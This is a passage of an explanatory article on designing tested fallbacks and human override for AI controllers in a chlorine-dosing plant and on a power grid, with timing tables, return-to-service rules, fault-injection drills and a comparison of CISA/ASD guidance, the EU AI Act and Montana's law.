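A car can stay parked for weeks, but an aircraft can circle an airport only until its fuel runs low. If the repair takes longer than the first fallback's holding time, a second fallback has to take over before that time runs out. The second fallback also has to pass both tests, with the first's holding time as its deadline.

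### A worked example with chlorine

In this example, an AI sets the chlorine dose for a town's drinking water. The plant is different from the water works in the earlier sections, and all the figures are invented. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much can harm the people who drink the water. Chlorine decays in the pipes, so the AI uses a forecast of the town's demand to estimate how long the water will stay in them. An analyser measures the chlorine in the treated water. The PLC can also run a conventional control loop, which raises the dose when the analyser reads low and lowers it when the analyser reads high.

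A tank holds six hours of treated water and dilutes any bad dose that reaches it. Suppose the water stays safe for only the first 30 minutes of wrong dosing. The operator on call lives 20 minutes away.

| Fault | Response | Detection | Switching | Response time | Total | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast missing | AI doses within a narrower range | 10 min | Under 1 s | None | 10 min | Weeks |
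| Model's weights fail a check | Conventional loop sets the dose | 5 min | Under 1 s | 1 min | 6 min | Weeks |
| Analyser frozen | Treatment stops, and the tank supplies the town | 15 min | Under 1 s | 2 min | 17 min | 6 hours |
| Analyser frozen | Operator sets the dose, without a stop | 15 min | 25 min | 10 min | 50 min | One shift |

Without the forecast, the AI still has a reading of the chlorine in the water, but it can't predict how much will be left at the last house. The PLC therefore keeps the dose between 1.5 and 2 milligrams per litre, instead of the AI's normal range of 1 to 3. This wastes some chlorine on cool days. A fixed range can also be wrong in unusual conditions, so if the analyser's reading leaves its target band, the PLC switches to the conventional loop.

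If the weights fail their check, the plant switches straight to the conventional loop. The check shows that the weights have changed but not how much harm the change does, and one altered bit can have no effect or ruin a model. Running more tests while the AI stays in charge would use up the 30 minutes for little benefit. The conventional loop reacts only after the chlorine level has moved, so the level will swing more than it did when the AI was working properly.

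Losing the analyser is worse, because the AI and the conventional loop both depend on it. The PLC could add chlorine in fixed proportion to the flow, but nobody would know if a change in the river water had used up the chlorine. It is safer to close the inlet, supply the town from the tank and call the operator.

Detection takes 15 minutes here because a frozen reading looks normal while the water is steady. To test for a frozen reading, the PLC can raise the dose slightly every so often and check that the reading changes. A signal that disappears altogether would show up within seconds.

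The operator alone is too slow. Even if the PLC detected the fault at once, the operator would need 35 minutes: 5 to answer the call, 20 to drive in, and 10 to test the water and set a dose. But once treatment has stopped, the deadline is six hours away, so the operator has enough time. The operator can then run the dosing by hand for a shift, testing the water every 15 minutes. If a new analyser takes two days to arrive, the owner needs relief staff for about five more shifts.

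The six-hour figure assumes a full tank and average demand. On a hot morning the town might use water at twice the average rate. In 35 minutes it would then use 70 minutes' worth of average supply, or 19% of the tank. The PLC should therefore never let the AI run the tank below about 30%, which leaves some margin for a slow drive.

Spare analysers make this stop less frequent. Suppose an analyser fails twice a year and takes a day to replace. With one analyser, the works would stop twice a year. With three analysers, any two of which are enough to keep running, it would stop about once in 15 years, provided they share no common cause of failure, such as a single sampling pipe.

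Faults can occur together, so the PLC needs a rule for choosing between responses. The simplest rule is to apply the most restrictive one. If the weights fail their check while the analyser is frozen, the PLC stops the works, because the conventional loop would be acting on a false reading.

### The same tests on a power grid

Suppose an AI controls a group of large batteries that help hold a grid at 50 Hz. In the earlier example of load shedding, a 10% shortfall in generation lowered the frequency by 1 Hz per second. At that rate, relays begin to disconnect customers after one second, when the frequency reaches 49.0 Hz. If the designer counts those disconnections as harm, the time to harm is one second.

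Handover fails the first test because a person could not even read the alarm in that time. Stopping the batteries would make the frequency fall faster, and if the grid loses power, hospitals and water pumps cannot keep running for long. A check on the weights every five minutes would also come far too late.

The remaining option is a backup that is already running. Each battery could follow a local rule with no learned parts:

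output = full power × (50 − frequency) / 0.5,

up to full power at 49.5 Hz. At 49.8 Hz the battery supplies 40% of its power. If it measures the frequency in 0.1 seconds and reaches the required output in another 0.5, the total is 0.6 seconds, which passes.

The AI would work above this rule without replacing it. It could decide every few minutes how full to keep each battery, within limits that the local equipment enforces. If the AI fails, the rule keeps running, so the time needed to detect the failure and switch control no longer counts toward the total response time. Somebody still has to find the damage, but has minutes to do it. This arrangement gives up some of what a fast AI might add, which is reasonable when the deadline is one second.

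The batteries have to pass the second test too. If they can supply full power for 30 minutes, and operators need 10 minutes to bring other power stations up, the operators can take over in time. As at the chlorine works, handing over to people works only as the second response, because the batteries, like the tank there, give them time to act. The rule also has to keep working through the voltage dips that come with many grid faults, or all the batteries could disconnect together.

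### Who may trigger each step, and who may reverse it

The specification also has to settle who has authority over each step. At the chlorine works it could look like this:

| Step | Who or what may start it | Latched | Who or what ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower range | The PLC or any operator | No | The PLC, after an hour of punctual forecasts |
| Conventional loop | The monitor, the PLC or any trained member of staff | Yes | An engineer from outside the shift, after repair and trials |
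| Stop | The PLC or the operator in charge | Yes | The operator on site, after testing the water by hand |

The AI may request any of these steps but cannot cancel one.

A failed check on the weights needs a latch. Each episode can involve six minutes of wrong dosing, which is well within the 30-minute limit, but if the fault came and went and the AI regained control each time, five episodes in an afternoon would use up all 30 minutes before the tank had recovered. The narrower range does not need a latch, because a missing forecast is an outside fault that leaves the model intact.

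The operator can flush the suspect water to waste and restart treatment by hand the same evening, while the AI stays out of service for weeks. Because treatment doesn't have to wait for the AI, much of the pressure to declare the AI repaired goes away.

Before the AI returns to service, the engineer needs to know why the check failed. The cause could be a worn memory chip, a botched update or an intruder. Reloading the approved weights would clear the alarm in each case, but the chip would fail again and the intruder could come back. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of ordinary machines and users. These logs would help the engineer find the cause by separating the doses the AI chose from the ones a person entered.

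The next step is to replay recorded days for which staff know a suitable dose, including a warm spell and a storm. After that, the AI can run in shadow mode, where it receives live measurements and computes doses that the PLC does not apply. As with drills, a clean record is only modest evidence. An AI that computes 2,016 doses in a week without a bad one could still average one bad dose every two or three days, and the river may hardly change during that week.

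Shadow running therefore cannot replace finding the cause. If the engineer finds and removes the cause, the AI could return within the narrower range first and get its full range back a few weeks later. If nobody finds it, the plant manager should have to accept the risk in writing or leave the AI out. The supplier can provide evidence but should not approve the AI's return, because it has a commercial interest in the decision.

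### Testing the sequence

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see whether the system responds as designed. At the chlorine works, testers would withhold the forecast, alter a weight in the running copy of the model and freeze the analyser's signal. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test an AI on dedicated equipment first, then on more realistic systems with hardware in the loop, and only then in production. The same order suits tests of the fallbacks. Testers can put a real PLC connected to a simulated plant through hundreds of faults without affecting anyone's water.

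The order in which faults occur matters, because the plant may already be in a fallback when the next one comes. Three faults can produce 15 different sequences, counting those in which only one or two occur, and testers can run them all. Ten faults can produce almost ten million, so testers have to concentrate on sequences that change the response, such as an analyser failing after the conventional loop has taken over. They should also inject faults at awkward moments, such as when a tank is low or the AI is halfway through returning to service.

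A simulator cannot show how a stiff valve or a tired operator will behave, so the owner also needs live drills. In one drill, testers would freeze the analyser's signal to the PLC. A technician would watch a second analyser that is not connected to the PLC, and call off the drill if the chlorine approached its limits. The team should record the times for detection, switching and response separately. If the valve takes six minutes to close instead of two, the total is 21 minutes and the drill still passes, but the valve needs attention before it gets slower.

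A drill can also change the specification. Suppose the operator gets a surprise call at three in the morning and takes 50 minutes to arrive instead of 20. The full response then takes 65 minutes, and at double demand the town would draw 36% of the tank in that time. The 30% minimum is too low, so the owner has to raise it or find an operator who lives closer.

The owner should repeat the tests after every change to the model, the PLC or the sensors. The tests should include the return to service, which staff will otherwise carry out for the first time after a real failure.

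### What the joint guidance asks

The joint guidance of December 2025 comes closest to this kind of specification. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. They want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to ordinary automation or manual control. They also ask operators to describe in their safety and incident procedures how staff can bypass or replace the AI, and to sign supplier contracts that give them control over disabling AI features.

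The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions. At the chlorine works, this would rule out using one to choose between the narrower range and a stop, but not using one to draft an incident log.

The agencies' guidance is voluntary and leaves the thresholds to the operator. Some of it is hard to apply literally. The agencies want AI systems to fail "without disrupting critical operations", but when the chlorine analyser fails, the safe choice is to stop treatment. They also advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because of delays. On the grid, a person in the loop would cause the delay, so the local rule has to take that person's place.

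### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and that they have a stop button that halts it in a safe state. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup or fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. *Recital 75* describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation.

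These provisions concern the AI system more than the plant. If the AI controlling the chlorine pump halts and nothing replaces it, the pump either stops or keeps its last setting. Both may be unsafe after 30 minutes, even though the software halted as intended. A careful supplier would read the undefined term "safe state" as covering the water as well as the software.

They also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed their start date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sold one unit before the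 deadline could keep installing identical controllers in private plants in 2029.

Whether the chlorine AI would count as high-risk is less certain. The law covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only purposes such as efficiency or convenience, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under that wording, a chlorine controller seems to qualify even if its supplier markets it as a way to save chemicals.

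The Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for comment until 23 June 2026, are narrower. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the operator's government must have designated it a critical entity. So if two towns run the same dosing software, it could be that only one of them is covered.

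The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples drawn from the draft. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, but no example covers chemical dosing. An AI that forecasts grid imbalances is not high-risk, although the Commission accepts that the AI's errors could affect grid stability. This exclusion leaves a gap, because a fallback that responds to a missing forecast would not help with a wrong one.

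### What Montana removed

Montana's lawmakers considered, then dropped, a requirement much closer to a tested fallback. As first introduced, *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to make a plan for running the facility without the AI, test that plan, and review it every year.

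The final text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only that the operator write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the AI. The Act sets no deadline for the policy and accepts a plan prepared under federal requirements instead. The duty applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. The Act exempts AI intended for a narrow procedural task, and an owner might argue that setting a pump's speed is such a task.

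The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Shelby argues that NIST's framework, like the EU's AI Act, does not by itself ensure that a service keeps running when its AI fails. A Montana water company could follow the NIST framework and still be unable to dose chlorine without its AI.

| Part of the specification | Joint guidance | EU Articles 14 and 15 | Montana's Act |
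|---|---|---|---|
| A way to take control from the AI | Recommended | Required | Not required |
| A time limit for the change | None | None | None |
| A minimum time the fallback must last | None | None | None |
| Conditions for the AI's return | None | None | None |
| Regular drills of the fallback | None | None | None |

Rules could hardly set one time limit for every kind of plant, since the chlorine works has 30 minutes and the grid has one second. But they could require each owner to work out a limit and show by testing that the plant meets it. Shelby describes a similar requirement that British financial regulators already impose. Firms must set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can bear, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible conditions.

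Shelby adds that a limit on downtime alone would not cover an AI that keeps running but performs worse. A water company would therefore need two limits, one for how long the town can go without fresh supply and another for how long it can receive wrongly dosed water. At the chlorine works, the first limit is six hours and the second is 30 minutes.
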